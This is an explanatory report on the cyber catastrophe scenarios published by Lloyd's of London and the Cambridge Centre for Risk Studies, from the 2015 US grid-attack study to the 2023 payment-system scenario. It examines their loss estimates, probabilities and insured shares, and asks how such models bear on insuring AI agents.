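# Lloyd's and Cambridge's cyber catastrophe scenarios and their relevance to AI

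## Why insurers build cyber catastrophe scenarios

In insurance, a cyber catastrophe is a computer attack or failure that causes losses at a very large number of firms at once. Insurers have seen very few of them, so they study invented ones. Since 2015 Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has published several such studies, some with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. Each study sets out a scenario, which is a hypothetical event, not a forecast, worked out in enough detail to estimate its cost.

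*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance industry, argues that the stakes of a correlated failure rise as AI agents become more numerous and more connected, and that AI insurance will need catastrophe models like those that cyber insurers increasingly use. Lloyd's did not build its scenarios for AI insurance, and none of its main cyber studies includes AI as a variable in its published figures, so the scenarios' relevance to AI depends on how they work.

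### Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre

Lloyd's, which describes itself as a marketplace, is not an insurance company. Its members, mostly large corporate groups, put up capital and form syndicates that accept the risks. Companies called managing agents run the syndicates and employ the underwriters who set prices. At the end of 2022, there were 77 syndicates and 52 managing agents (Lloyd's, *How the market works*). The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market and enforces its rules, but it has no authority to write insurance in its own name, according to the UK government's guidance page *The insurance industry*. Each syndicate manages its own policies, while the Corporation also has to consider how a single event would affect all the syndicates together.

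The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies studies low-probability, high-consequence risks, especially losses that begin with the disruption of one business system and spread through connected networks. It is part of the university's business school and receives support from the corporate and financial sectors. The Centre has close ties to Lloyd's. Trevor Maynard was Lloyd's head of exposure management when the first joint cyber report came out in 2015, and by 2023 he was the Centre's executive director of systemic risks.

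### Ten thousand firms and one cause

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1m in any year. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms claim in a typical year, give or take 10. The insurer then pays out roughly $100m, which it can cover by charging each firm a premium a little over $10,000.

If the 1% is instead the chance that a flaw in software they all run strikes every firm on the same day, the average cost is still $100m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. To have enough money for all but the worst year in 200, it needs $10bn, compared with less than $130m when the losses are independent. Taking on more customers would not help. Independent losses partly cancel out, so their year-to-year variation grows only with the square root of the number of firms, whereas the loss from a shared flaw doubles when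 the number of firms doubles.

Correlated losses are losses that tend to occur together because they share a cause. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of policies that one event could trigger together. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) models accumulation episodes as a separate loss added to ordinary claims. It draws that loss from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, and makes its scale proportional to the number of policyholders.

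Property insurers have long limited accumulation by not insuring too many houses on one stretch of coast. A hurricane in southern Florida does little damage in California. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses that contrast to ask whether anyone can be as confident about cyber risk. A hospital in Ohio and a retailer in Spain can suffer losses at the same time if they share a cloud provider and it goes down. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models ordinary years and outage years as separate regimes, because a portfolio that looks diversified in ordinary years may be badly exposed in an outage year.

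### What claims history cannot supply

Motor insurers can use last year's accidents to price next year's. Pricing rare, very large losses (the tail of the distribution) from past losses requires a long record. A 1-in-200-year event has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, and its return period, the average time between events at least that large, is 200 years. Twenty years of perfect claims data would have about a 90% chance of containing no such event. Even two centuries of data may contain very few. In slides on financial crises, Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) tabulated two 200-year records of crashes, one with a single crash of more than 50% and the other with two.

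Cyber insurers have far less than two centuries of records to draw on. When Lloyd's and Cambridge wrote *Business Blackout* (2015), their study of an attack on the US power grid, no cyber attack had yet caused catastrophe-level losses across many companies. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* describes a later dataset of events that caused at least $800m in economic losses. Its compilers chose that threshold to include as many events as possible, but still found extremely few.

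More data would only partly help, because cyber risk keeps changing. Attackers change their methods, firms change their software, and courts and insurers change what a policy pays for. *Business Blackout* concludes that insurers should assess cyber risk "technically rather than statistically", which means working out what an attacker could do to a system and what would follow. There is no agreed way to do this. Insurers pass a notably higher share of cyber risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, than they do in other lines of business, which is a sign that they are uncomfortable holding it.

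### From a story to a bill

Modellers build a scenario in four steps. First, they write a narrative that sets out who attacks, by what route, and what stops the attackers from doing worse. Second, they turn the narrative into a footprint, which is the set of machines, places or customers that fail and how long they stay down. A power cut has a physical footprint, described by the number of people and states without electricity and the number of days the outage lasts. For a software failure, the footprint is the list of firms that depend on the product. Third, they translate the footprint into an economic shock, such as a fall in exports or in the hours people can work, and feed the shock into a model of the economy. Finally, they estimate the claims under each type of insurance policy that affected firms hold.

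Each step takes the previous one's output as given, so even a very careful claims analysis can't correct a footprint that is twice too large. Modellers deal with this partly by running variants. Cambridge Judge Business School's *'Cambridge Stress Test Series' launched with four timely risk reports* (2014) summarises one of the Centre's earlier stress tests, in which an insider plants a "logic bomb" in a widely used database product and it corrupts data unnoticed for 15 months. In the standard version, the world economy lost $4.5trn over five years. Harsher assumptions about the impact raised the loss to $7.4trn and $8.8trn, and extending the harshest version to two years before discovery raised it to $15trn. Because estimates for the same attack vary this much, quoting any one of them alone could mislead.

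The losses in that example are measured as GDP@Risk, the Centre's usual measure, which is the total gap over five years between forecast output without a catastrophe and modelled output after one. In Lloyd's City Risk Index, however, GDP@Risk is an average annual loss that counts the years without a disaster. For example, Lloyd's *Man-made risks forecast to cost world's cities $320bn each year on average* gives a GDP@Risk of $2.7bn a year for a Los Angeles earthquake, although an extreme earthquake could cost the city $380.4bn. This report uses the term only in the five-year sense.

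The Los Angeles figures also show the difference between a conditional loss, which is the loss if the event happens, and an expected loss, which is that loss multiplied by the event's probability. Headlines nearly always report the conditional loss, which is far larger and can be calculated without estimating how likely the scenario is.

Insurers would pay only the insured loss, which is the part of the economic loss that policies cover after deductibles (the first part of a loss, which the customer bears) and policy limits. In a cyber catastrophe, much of the insured loss could come from firms that no one attacked, through contingent business interruption insurance. This covers income a firm loses because a supplier or other outside company has failed (Lloyd's, 2024).

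Insurers may also face claims for "silent cyber" losses, which are cyber losses that a policy neither includes nor excludes. For example, a factory's property policy may cover fire but have no terms for fires started by malware. In 2015 silent cyber was a major uncertainty, because insurers might have exposure for which they had charged no premium. Lloyd's has since required its underwriters to state whether such policies cover cyber losses, and the last phase of that change finished in July 2021, according to Lloyd's *Non Affirmative cyber* (2022). An insured loss estimated in 2015 is therefore based on policy wordings that the market has partly rewritten.

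### Who made what

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre launched *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) on 8 July 2015 as the first report on the insurance implications of a major cyber attack. The City Risk Index, also based on Cambridge research, followed later that year. It covered 301 cities and 18 threats, including cyber attack, and estimated that $4.6trn of output was at risk over ten years, Insurance Journal reported. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre published an updated index in June 2018, but it used a new method, so its results can't be compared with those of the first.

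Lloyd's produced its next two cyber studies with modelling firms instead of Cambridge. It worked with Cyence on *Counting the Cost* (2017), which covers failures of cloud services and operating systems, and with AIR Worldwide on *Cloud Down* (2018). It returned to Cambridge for a series of systemic risk scenarios, which it began publishing in October 2023. Lloyd's uses "systemic risk" to mean an unlikely, high-impact event that hits either a systemically important global enterprise or many sectors, societies or economies.

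That series consists of separate scenarios that share a data tool. According to Lloyd's *Building global resilience against systemic risk*, the tool covers 107 countries and three levels of severity: major, severe and extreme. Lloyd's promised nine scenarios in its 2023 announcement on extreme weather, but in 2025 it described the space weather scenario as the seventh and final one.

### Cyber beside other catastrophes

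The seven quite different disasters in the series can be compared because one team estimated the cost of each in the same unit. The cyber scenario is Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a payment system (2023). The others include economic stagnation (2024), a volcanic eruption (2024) and a human pandemic (2024).

| Scenario | Five-year conditional loss | Mildest to most extreme version | Published expected loss |
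|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical conflict | $14.5trn | $7.8trn–$50trn | none in the announcement |
| Pandemic | $13.6trn | $7.3trn–$41.7trn | $396bn |
| Economic stagnation | $5.2trn | $4.6trn–$16.9trn | $62bn |
| Extreme weather | about $5trn | $3trn–$17.6trn | $711bn |
| Cyber attack | $3.5trn | $2.2trn–$16trn | $140bn |
| Space weather | $2.4trn | $1.2trn–$9.1trn | $17bn |
| Volcanic eruption | $1.6trn | $1.3trn–$4.8trn | $14bn |

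The conditional loss in the table is the average of the three severities, weighted by their probabilities. Since the mildest version is also the most likely, the average is near the bottom of the range. Cyber ranks fifth of seven on this measure, at around half a percent of world output over the five years. On expected loss it ranks third of the six scenarios that have a figure, well ahead of stagnation, because the modellers gave the attack a total probability of about 4% and stagnation only about 1.2%. Cyber's rank therefore depends heavily on the probabilities, which are the least well-founded numbers in the exercise. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* describes its own probabilities as scenario assumptions that should not be read as estimates of the true risk.

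The published probabilities have problems even on their own terms. Lloyd's gives the three severities of extreme weather chances of 2.29%, 1.10% and 0.30%. These total 3.69%, and 3.69% of $5trn is about $185bn, far below the published expected loss of $711bn. Cyber ranks third with either figure. Lloyd's also says that the chances refer to the next five years, yet it labels the 2.29% event "1 in 50-year", and an event with a 50-year return period has nearly a 10% chance of happening within five years. The percentages look annual. Lloyd's methodology page also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. Anyone comparing these expected losses with annual insurance premiums could be wrong by a factor of nearly five.

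The series uses two kinds of model, so regional losses cannot always be added together. In an aggregating model, one event spreads around the world, and country losses add up to regional losses and then to the global total. In the cyber scenario, for example, regional losses add up to about $3.4trn, close to the headline figure. In a non-aggregating model, each regional figure assumes that the event centres on that region, so the figures describe alternative events. The regional losses in the extreme weather scenario, which uses this kind of model, add up to almost $19trn against a global loss of $5trn, but that sum is meaningless because the scenario does not assume that all those disasters happen together.

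Lloyd's systemic risk research does not set how much capital a syndicate must hold. For stress testing, the market has a separate, mandatory set of scenarios, listed in Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*. These include windstorms, earthquakes, a UK flood and terrorism, and the compulsory events for 2026 also include cyber risks. Every syndicate must report its estimated losses from the compulsory events. The methodology page says that the systemic risk research is not meant to "replace or inform" these mandatory scenarios, which are also hard to keep current. Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of market performance, told Insurance Times that the market is replacing one of its cyber scenarios because the ways cyber losses arise are "constantly changing".

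## The 2015 attack on the US power grid

*Business Blackout* describes a single hypothetical attack, which its Cambridge modellers named Erebos. An unidentified group hires programmers who get malware into power station control rooms in the northeastern United States, where it goes undetected for months. On a July day the attackers use it to damage 50 generators in quick succession. The regional grid becomes unstable, undamaged power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power.

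Repairs delay the return of power. Utilities also hesitate to reconnect the remaining generators because they don't know what destroyed the others. About half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Investigators take a year to understand the attack and never identify the attackers. This anonymity affects who pays. Lloyd's wanted to study what private insurers would pay, so the story avoids anything the US government would certify as terrorism, which could bring in federal money, or declare an act of war, which most policies exclude.

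The scenario has a standard version, S1, a longer one, S2, and an extreme one, X1.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% of power returns | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Outage-days | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Electricity not supplied | 9.85 TWh | 21.05 TWh | 36.03 TWh |
| Direct loss | $60.9bn | $130.2bn | $222.8bn |
| GDP@Risk over five years | $243bn | $544bn | $1,024bn |
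| Insured loss | $21.4bn | $40.0bn | $71.1bn |

One outage-day is a day with the whole region without power, or two days with half of it without power. S1 lasts two weeks but totals only 3.78 outage-days because most customers get their power back early. The extra generators in X1 lengthen the blackout but don't widen the area it affects.

### Pricing the missing electricity

Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) shows how the electricity companies' lost sales were calculated. The region uses 951 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year. Since 3.78 days is 1.04% of a year, S1 leaves 9.85 TWh unsupplied. At ordinary prices, the companies lose $1.15bn in sales. This is the smallest loss in the study and the best supported, because the modellers calculated it in two ways and the results were within 5% of each other.

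Their customers lose much more. Economists call a customer's loss per undelivered kilowatt-hour the "value of lost load". The modellers used $37.08 for wholesale and retail trade, so that sector loses $14.35bn by going without 0.387 TWh. Households go without 3.4 TWh, but at $2.21 per kilowatt-hour they lose only $7.5bn. The same calculation for all 16 sectors gives a direct loss of $60.9bn, or about $6.20 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 50 times what customers pay for the electricity.

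The values come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria. Lloyd's justifies using them by arguing that the relative impacts on different sectors should be similar in the United States. That may be true, but the calculation also uses the absolute values. If American shops use more electricity than Austrian ones for the same sales, they lose less for each kilowatt-hour not supplied.

The survey also covers only outages of up to 48 hours, and most of its values are still falling at that point. A retailer loses $80.98 per kilowatt-hour in a four-hour outage and less than half that in a two-day one. The modellers applied the 48-hour values to outages of up to four weeks and called this a worst case. As a result, the direct loss rises in proportion to the length of the blackout, although the main report describes the marginal direct cost as decreasing. Household values rise with time,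 from $1.70 to $2.21, and the survey has no data on what they would be in the third week.

The technical appendix puts the region's annual output at $4.97trn, which is $13.6bn a day, or about $51bn over 3.78 days. By this rough check, the direct loss is larger than everything the region would have produced in that time. This is possible, because spoiled stock and household inconvenience are real costs that GDP doesn't count. But a loss that large allows little for output that firms maintain on backup power or make up afterwards.

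The printed figures for lost electricity also disagree. For S1, Lloyd's main report gives 7.2 TWh at average demand and 9.9 TWh at peak demand, while the appendix gives 9.9 and 18.5 TWh. For S2 and X1, the average-demand figures match and the peak-demand figures differ by about 7%. The main report's two S1 figures may be swapped, with 7.2 a misprint for 17.2, the peak-demand figure implied by the appendix's outage-days. The dollar losses all use 9.85 TWh, so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

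### How $243bn comes out of 3.78 days

The $60.9bn is not a step on the way to the headline figure. The modellers reached GDP@Risk by a separate route, starting from people instead of kilowatt-hours. The region has 29.5% of the US population. They assumed that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half during the outage, and spread the effect over a 91-day quarter:

29.5% × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 50% = 0.61%

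US consumption and labour each take a shock of that size. Exports stop completely in the affected area, which gives a national shock of 1.32%. That figure fits the region's 32% share of GDP better than its share of population. The modellers also cut market confidence by 5% in S1, 10% in S2 and 20% in X1, round numbers that they did not derive from the arithmetic above. They then fed all four shocks into a model of the economy from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. For S1, it projected a five-year loss of $243bn and a return to the economy's earlier path before the end of the third year.

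The $243bn loss equals about 18 days of the region's entire output, from fewer than four outage-days. A 0.61% fall in national output for one quarter would cost only about $24bn. Most of the $243bn must therefore come from the confidence shock and the slow recovery in the model, the parts of the calculation least connected to electricity.

Indirect losses plausibly grow faster than direct ones as an outage lengthens. A factory can run on its stock of parts for a few days, but then its customers run short too. After several weeks, some businesses move, foreign investors go elsewhere, and confidence stays low for several quarters. GDP@Risk is 4.0 times the direct loss in S1 and 4.6 times in X1. Part of this rise comes from the scenario's assumptions, though, because the outage is 3.7 times as long in X1 as in S1 while the assumed loss of confidence is four times as large.

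The choice of economic model may matter more than any of these inputs. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) applied three methods to the blackouts that Hurricane Ian caused in 2022. All three started from the same estimate of lost electricity and a direct shock of $99m, but they gave indirect losses to US GDP of $67m, $176m and $8.68bn, the highest about 130 times the lowest. *Business Blackout* reports the output of only one model, so the gap between S1 and X1 shows how losses differ between blackouts, not how uncertain the estimate for each blackout is.

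### Who would claim

Insurers would pay about 9% of the economic loss in S1 and 7% in X1. Lloyd's divides the claims among six kinds of claimant (the amounts here are rounded):

| Claimant | S1 | X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power generation companies | $4.5bn | $13.1bn |
| Suppliers that the generation companies sue | $2.3bn | $3.2bn |
| Companies that lose power | $10.5bn | $38.8bn |
| Companies hit through their suppliers or customers | $3.7bn | $15.3bn |
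| Homeowners | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Organisers of cancelled events | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |
| Total | $21.4bn | $71.1bn |

Repairing the generators costs insurers $633m in S1. The power companies claim six times as much for the electricity they can't sell during the months of repair. They also sue the firms that supplied their generators, control systems and security software. The modellers assume that they win about 90% of what they ask for, even from software firms whose contracts disclaim liability. Homeowners claim the same amount in every variant because the food in their freezers spoils after a day, so a longer outage doesn't add to their losses.

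Contingent business interruption accounts for $9.7bn (45%) of the S1 total and 53% of the X1 total. Most of it ($6.8bn in S1) falls under "suppliers extensions", clauses that pay a firm when a utility fails. The other $2.9bn is "critical vendor" cover, which pays when an important supplier fails.

Whether insurers would have to pay the $6.8bn depends on how courts interpret the cause of the damage. A typical suppliers extension covers failures that result from fire, lightning, explosion or aircraft impact, and doesn't mention malware. The modellers assume that courts would treat a burnt-out generator as fire damage, and Lloyd's says it included fires and explosions in the scenario to make that reading more credible. If courts decided that the cause was a cyber attack rather than a fire, insurers could avoid paying much of this sum, which is the largest item in the insured loss.

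Other legal assumptions keep the total down. The modellers assume that policies pay nothing if they exclude malicious computer attacks or cover only failures close to the insured property. If claimants overturned these and similar refusals, the S1 loss would rise by at least $5.5bn, about a quarter. Most of these disputes concern silent cyber, and the policy wordings on it have changed since 2015.

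Suppliers extensions usually pay only after a waiting period of 28 days, or less commonly 14 or 7. In S1, 90% of the power is back within two weeks, and an average backup generator carries about 14 days of fuel. Few sites should therefore qualify for payment, and the $6.8bn total implies that few do, since at the assumed $600,000 a day it pays for about 11,300 days of interruption among some 38,000 insured sites. Yet *Business Blackout Appendix 1* (2015), Lloyd's guide for insurers estimating their own losses, assumes in its mildest case that a quarter of eligible policyholders lose between 15 and 30 days of business. The total is consistent with this assumption only if many firms stay shut long after their power returns, or if most of the lost days fall within the waiting period.

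The critical vendor figure comes from multiplying a series of percentages. The modellers start with about 90,000 large facilities in the United States. They assume that 95% have the relevant insurance, a third of those name their main suppliers, 80% of the suppliers are American, 30% of those are in the blackout, and fewer than a quarter of those fail to deliver. After waiting periods, about 1,300 companies can claim. Each percentage is reasonable on its own, but halving any one of them would halve the result. The estimate also leaves out companies abroad that depend on American suppliers.

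### What "1 in 200" refers to

Lloyd's describes the scenario as improbable but "within the benchmark return period of 1:200" that insurers must be able to withstand. According to the University of Cambridge's *Developing cyber risk management for Lloyd's of London*, the market adopted the scenario as a stress test that every syndicate had to report on each year.

According to Annex C of the study, the modellers matched the scenario's variants roughly to the losses of generating capacity that accidents or bad weather might cause once in 50 years (S1), once in 100 (S2) and once in 200 (X1). These frequencies do not take into account how often anyone would attempt the attack or how often they would succeed, and the study does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

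The weather figures are also unreliable. The modellers collected data on 1,102 US outages from 2002 to 2014 and extrapolated from those 13 years to events that happen once in 200 years. They removed values that made no sense but missed some. The technical appendix lists a thunderstorm in July 2012 as cutting off 330,000 megawatts (MW) in one of the scenario's two grid regions, but peak demand in both regions together is 194,000 MW. The same entry shows 153 million customers without power in an area where 93 million people live. Thunderstorms from that month make up seven of the ten largest losses of electricity on the list.

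Entries like these inflate the losses that the modellers estimated for each return period. Lloyd's puts the 1-in-200-year loss at 178 TWh, although the two regions would use only 136.8 TWh if they ran at peak demand for 30 days. Without the July 2012 storms, the largest loss on the list is 3.7 TWh, from Hurricane Ike in 2008, and S1 is more than two and a half times that. A blackout as large as S1 is therefore probably rarer than its 1-in-50 label, even before considering how likely an attack is.

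The variants don't fit the inflated benchmarks either. S1 loses at most 18.5 TWh, against a supposed 1-in-50-year loss of 45 TWh, and X1 loses about 68 TWh, against a benchmark of 178 TWh. An insurer could use the scenario to find out which of its policies would pay out, but not to set a premium.

### What holds the attackers back

Insurers in 2015 worried that a few lines of malicious code could spread everywhere at almost no cost. Annex C argues against this, and is among the most useful parts of the study because it explains why the blackout stops where it does.

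The grid is built to cope with the loss of a generator. To start a cascade, the attackers must remove more than 18,000 MW all at once, at a time of peak demand. If they damaged generators one after another over several days, operators would notice a pattern after two or three and take the rest safely offline. To black out the rest of the country, the attackers would have to repeat the attack in six more regions. Software also rarely damages a generator beyond repair, which limits how long the blackout can last.

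Variety also protects the grid. Around 150 companies run power stations in the area, with different generators, control software and security arrangements, so a method that works at one plant may fail at another. In the scenario, the attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective equipment stops them at 57% of the control rooms. The modellers assume that 10% of generators are vulnerable. The two regions have 676 large generators, so the attackers have about 70 to choose from and need about 50. If only 5% were vulnerable, they would have 34, and generators of average size would leave them short of the 18,000 MW they need. They would cause a costly series of breakdowns, but probably no regional blackout. A modest change in one assumption can therefore remove nearly all of the loss, but this is hard to see from the three variants because the attack succeeds in all of them.

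The attackers also need time, which increases their risk of being discovered. They have to research many systems, find several weaknesses and hope that nobody fixes them first. Every rehearsal might give them away. In the scenario, some power companies do notice unusual traffic, but they mistake it for a fault, wipe the machines and don't tell one another. Lloyd's and Cambridge estimate that the operation would cost multiple millions of dollars and take a skilled team many months. Of the limits on the attackers, AI seems most likely to ease the need for skilled labour, whereas the 18,000 MW threshold is a property of the grid.

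Few groups have both the means and a motive to attack the grid. Criminal gangs could make money more easily elsewhere, and activists have not shown the necessary organisation. A disgruntled employee could help but couldn't do it alone. Terrorist groups have tended to prefer attacks that kill many people. That leaves teams working for hostile states, which have the resources but also reason to fear American retaliation. Annex C treats them as among the few plausible candidates, perhaps acting through a proxy or after a miscalculation. This is a sensible way to judge likelihood, which makes it odder that the 1-in-200 label is based on storms.

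### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

A blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected 60 million people, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. Both countries lost their entire load, a total of more than 31,000 MW, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, Digital Substation reported. The blackout was not caused by a cyber attack. ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, published the final report of an expert panel, which found many interacting causes, including poor voltage control and generators disconnecting.

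The event tests the assumption that consumption halves. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate that Spanish household spending fell by 34% that day. The power failed at about half past twelve, after a normal morning, so a 50% fall during the hours without electricity looks reasonable. Over the next two days people spent more than usual, which reduced the net loss to 15% of a normal Monday's spending. The shock in *Business Blackout* doesn't include a rebound. If people had made up the same proportion of lost spending, the 0.61% fall in consumption would have been about 0.27%. They would probably make up less after two weeks without power, because some purchases, such as restaurant meals, are mostly skipped rather than postponed.

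Estimates of the total cost to Spain vary by source and by what they include. CaixaBank Research estimated a GDP loss of less than €400m, assuming that only household consumption suffered. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) gives the Spanish government's preliminary upper limit of €800m, including €400m of lost industrial production. The business lobby CEOE estimated €1.6bn, or 0.1% of annual GDP, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025).

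Even the lobby's figure is only a little over a third of one day's national output. If the average Spanish customer was without power for eight hours, Spain lost about 1.1 days of output per day of outage, compared with the 4.7 implied by S1. This doesn't refute the $243bn, because a long, unexplained and hostile blackout should do more damage per day than one that is over by the next morning. But it shows that much of that figure depends on effects that the Iberian blackout was too short to produce.

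The insured share is closer to that in S1. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS made an early estimate of €100m to €300m in insured losses in Spain, according to Reinsurance News. That is 6% to 19% of the CEOE figure, compared with 9% in S1. But the claims would have to be of a different kind, because the outage lasted sixteen hours and a firm usually has to wait 7 to 28 days under a suppliers extension. Spain's experience therefore can't be used to test the largest category of insured loss in the scenario.

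## Attacks on shared software and payment systems

The attack in *Business Blackout* is limited to a regional grid, but failures in shared software aren't limited by geography. Firms that rent computing power from different cloud companies may still depend on the same hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into many virtual machines for separate customers. A fault in it can stop all of them at once. Their insurer probably doesn't know what software their suppliers run, even though it knows where the firms are.

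*Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017) describes a near miss in 2015, when Amazon twice had to restart cloud servers to repair Xen, a hypervisor that several large cloud companies use. One flaw, which nobody had noticed for more than seven years, could have let an attacker take control of a whole server.

### A cloud failure and an operating-system flaw

In Maynard's cloud scenario, one of a group of environmental activists helps write a feature for an open-source hypervisor and hides a fault in the code, which reviewers miss. Cloud companies install the new version over the following year. On a preset date, their servers begin to crash and restart repeatedly. Engineers take 24 hours to find the fault and another 24 to write a fix. The best-equipped cloud companies then need at least six hours to restart their most important regions, and their customers need at least one more, for a total outage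 of at least 55 hours. Customers of smaller cloud companies may wait nearly six days.

In the operating-system scenario, an analyst leaves a report on a train. It describes a flaw in an operating system with 45% of the market. Someone sells the report on the dark web, and within three weeks criminals are using the flaw to steal data. The victims don't notice for 18 weeks. The first patch fails to stop a fifth of the attacks. A complete patch follows two weeks later, but more than 3% of companies are still exposed three months after that.

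No public register lists which companies depend on which software, so the modelling firm Cyence built its own from internet traffic, automated checks of the software in use, and published information. The register covered companies in the US, Canada, the UK and Europe with annual revenue above $20m. Cyence then simulated each attack many times. For the cloud failure, it varied the length of the outage, how far each company relied on the cloud and how well backup plans worked. For the operating-system flaw, it varied the share of companies breached and the size of the breach.

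| | Average loss | 95% range | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud failure, large | $4.6bn | $1.6bn–$10.9bn | $0.6bn | 13% |
| Cloud failure, extreme | $53.1bn | $15.6bn–$121.4bn | $8.1bn | 15% |
| Operating-system flaw, large | $9.7bn | $4.1bn–$15.6bn | $0.8bn | 8% |
| Operating-system flaw, extreme | $28.7bn | $20.5bn–$34.2bn | $2.1bn | 7% |

The highest figure, $121bn, is the top of the range for an extreme cloud failure and more than twice the average. All the figures count direct costs, such as lost income and the expense of dealing with a breach. They exclude property damage, injuries, reputational damage and any wider slump, so they aren't comparable with the $243bn GDP loss from the grid attack. The tables also give no return period for "large" or "extreme" failures. The cloud story fits only the extreme version, because a large failure lasts 12 to 18 hours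 and the engineers in the story need longer than that just to find the fault.

In the extreme case, the operating-system flaw costs about half as much as the cloud failure, even though it exposes nearly half the market. Maynard compares the flaw to an unlocked back door in a warehouse, where thieves can get in but still have to find the valuables by hand. Although every company that shares the flaw is exposed at once, the losses depend on how many networks the criminals have time to search.

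Most of the loss is uninsured. Cyence assumed that between 2% and 15% of companies buy cyber insurance, with limits of 1% to 3% of annual revenue, and that at most half of the limit applies when a supplier fails. A company with revenue of $2bn could therefore claim at most $10m to $30m for a cloud failure. On those assumptions, 15% looks high for the insured share of the loss (the study's figure of 17% doesn't match its own dollar amounts). It is possible only if the companies that buy insurance also lose the most. An $8.1bn claim would still have been two and a half times the world's cyber premiums in 2017.

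For *Cloud Down*, AIR Worldwide replaced estimates based on cloud companies' market shares with records linking 12.4 million US businesses to their suppliers, Lloyd's explains. Using these records, AIR estimated that an outage of three to six days at a leading provider would cost the US $15bn, of which insurers would pay up to $3bn, according to Lloyd's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (2018). Finance bears 32% of the extreme loss in Cyence's model and 3% in AIR's.

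### Ransomware by email

The Cambridge Centre modelled a different kind of shared weakness for CyRiM, a Singapore-based research project that Lloyd's helped found. In CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), employees receive an email, apparently from their payroll department, about a year-end bonus. When one of them opens the attachment, ransomware encrypts every computer on the company's network and forwards the email to everyone in their address books. The ransomware encrypts nearly 30 million devices in 24 hours, and the criminals demand $700 for each.

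In the mildest version of the scenario, the malware affects one operating system, which runs on 43% of the world's devices, and causes a loss of $85bn. If it also affects a second operating system, it can reach 97% of devices and the loss rises to $159bn. If it also wipes backups, the loss reaches $193bn. Insurers pay $10bn in the mildest version and $27bn in the worst, which is 12% and 14% of the loss.

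The Bashe scenario is based on WannaCry, a real ransomware attack of 2017, but without the attackers' mistakes. WannaCry exploited a flaw that already had a patch, and a researcher halted its spread by registering a web address for $10.69. The attackers couldn't tell which victims had paid, and they earned less than $150,000. Bashe's attackers avoid these problems and infect about 100 times as many devices. The loss in the mildest version of the scenario is a modest extrapolation, at only about 11 times the $8bn that CyRiM gives for WannaCry.

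### A corrupted payment update

The 2023 scenario is much larger. Attackers hide malicious code in software that the financial industry uses to confirm transactions, and a routine update carries it into tens of thousands of networks within seconds, where it opens a back door. For days or weeks, customers can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The attackers also scramble data and divert money to their own accounts, and some of the damage stays hidden for months. Response teams deal with one breach after another. Even after repairs, people have less confidence in banks, regulators tighten the rules, and trade suffers, according to Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime*.

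The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* points to an awkward step in the scenario: the attackers divert money through a system that has supposedly stopped clearing payments. Payments also run on several independent systems, so several unprecedented attacks would have to succeed together. The British government's National Risk Register gives even an attack on a single network a "remote chance".

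Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that most payment companies have their own software, with potentially few common dependencies, and that consumer payments, data storage and lending between banks have little in common. This is a serious problem for the scenario, which relies on a shared dependency to make the losses happen together.

The loss is also harder to check than the one in *Business Blackout*, because Lloyd's public account gives the length of the payment freeze only as "days/weeks" and doesn't show how a freeze of that length would lead to lost GDP. Lloyd's considered each country's e-commerce activity and the productivity of its financial sector, and estimated losses of $1.1trn for the United States, $470bn for China and $200bn for Japan, with a full recovery by the third year.

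The three severities differ in what the attack damages. An attack on availability stops systems from working, one on confidentiality exposes private data, and one on integrity corrupts data.

| Severity | What the attack damages | Probability | Five-year loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Availability | 3.32% | $2.2trn | $73bn |
| Severe | Availability and confidentiality | 0.50% | about $9trn (implied) | about $46bn |
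| Extreme | Availability, confidentiality and integrity | 0.12% | $16trn | $19bn |

Lloyd's announcement omits the loss for the severe version, but it can be estimated from the other figures. The three versions' probabilities add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of the $3.5trn weighted average is $138bn, which matches the published expected loss of $140bn after rounding. The major and extreme versions account for $92bn of the $138bn. Dividing the remaining $46bn by the severe version's probability of 0.50% gives a loss of roughly $9trn. The result is approximate because the inputs are rounded and Lloyd's gives the lowest loss as $2.2trn in one place and $2.3trn in another.

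The $3.5trn figure is the expected loss across all versions of the attack, and no single version costs exactly that amount. If the attack happened, there would be about a five-in-six chance of the major version, which would cost $2.2trn. The extreme version would cost the most but accounts for only 14% of the expected loss.

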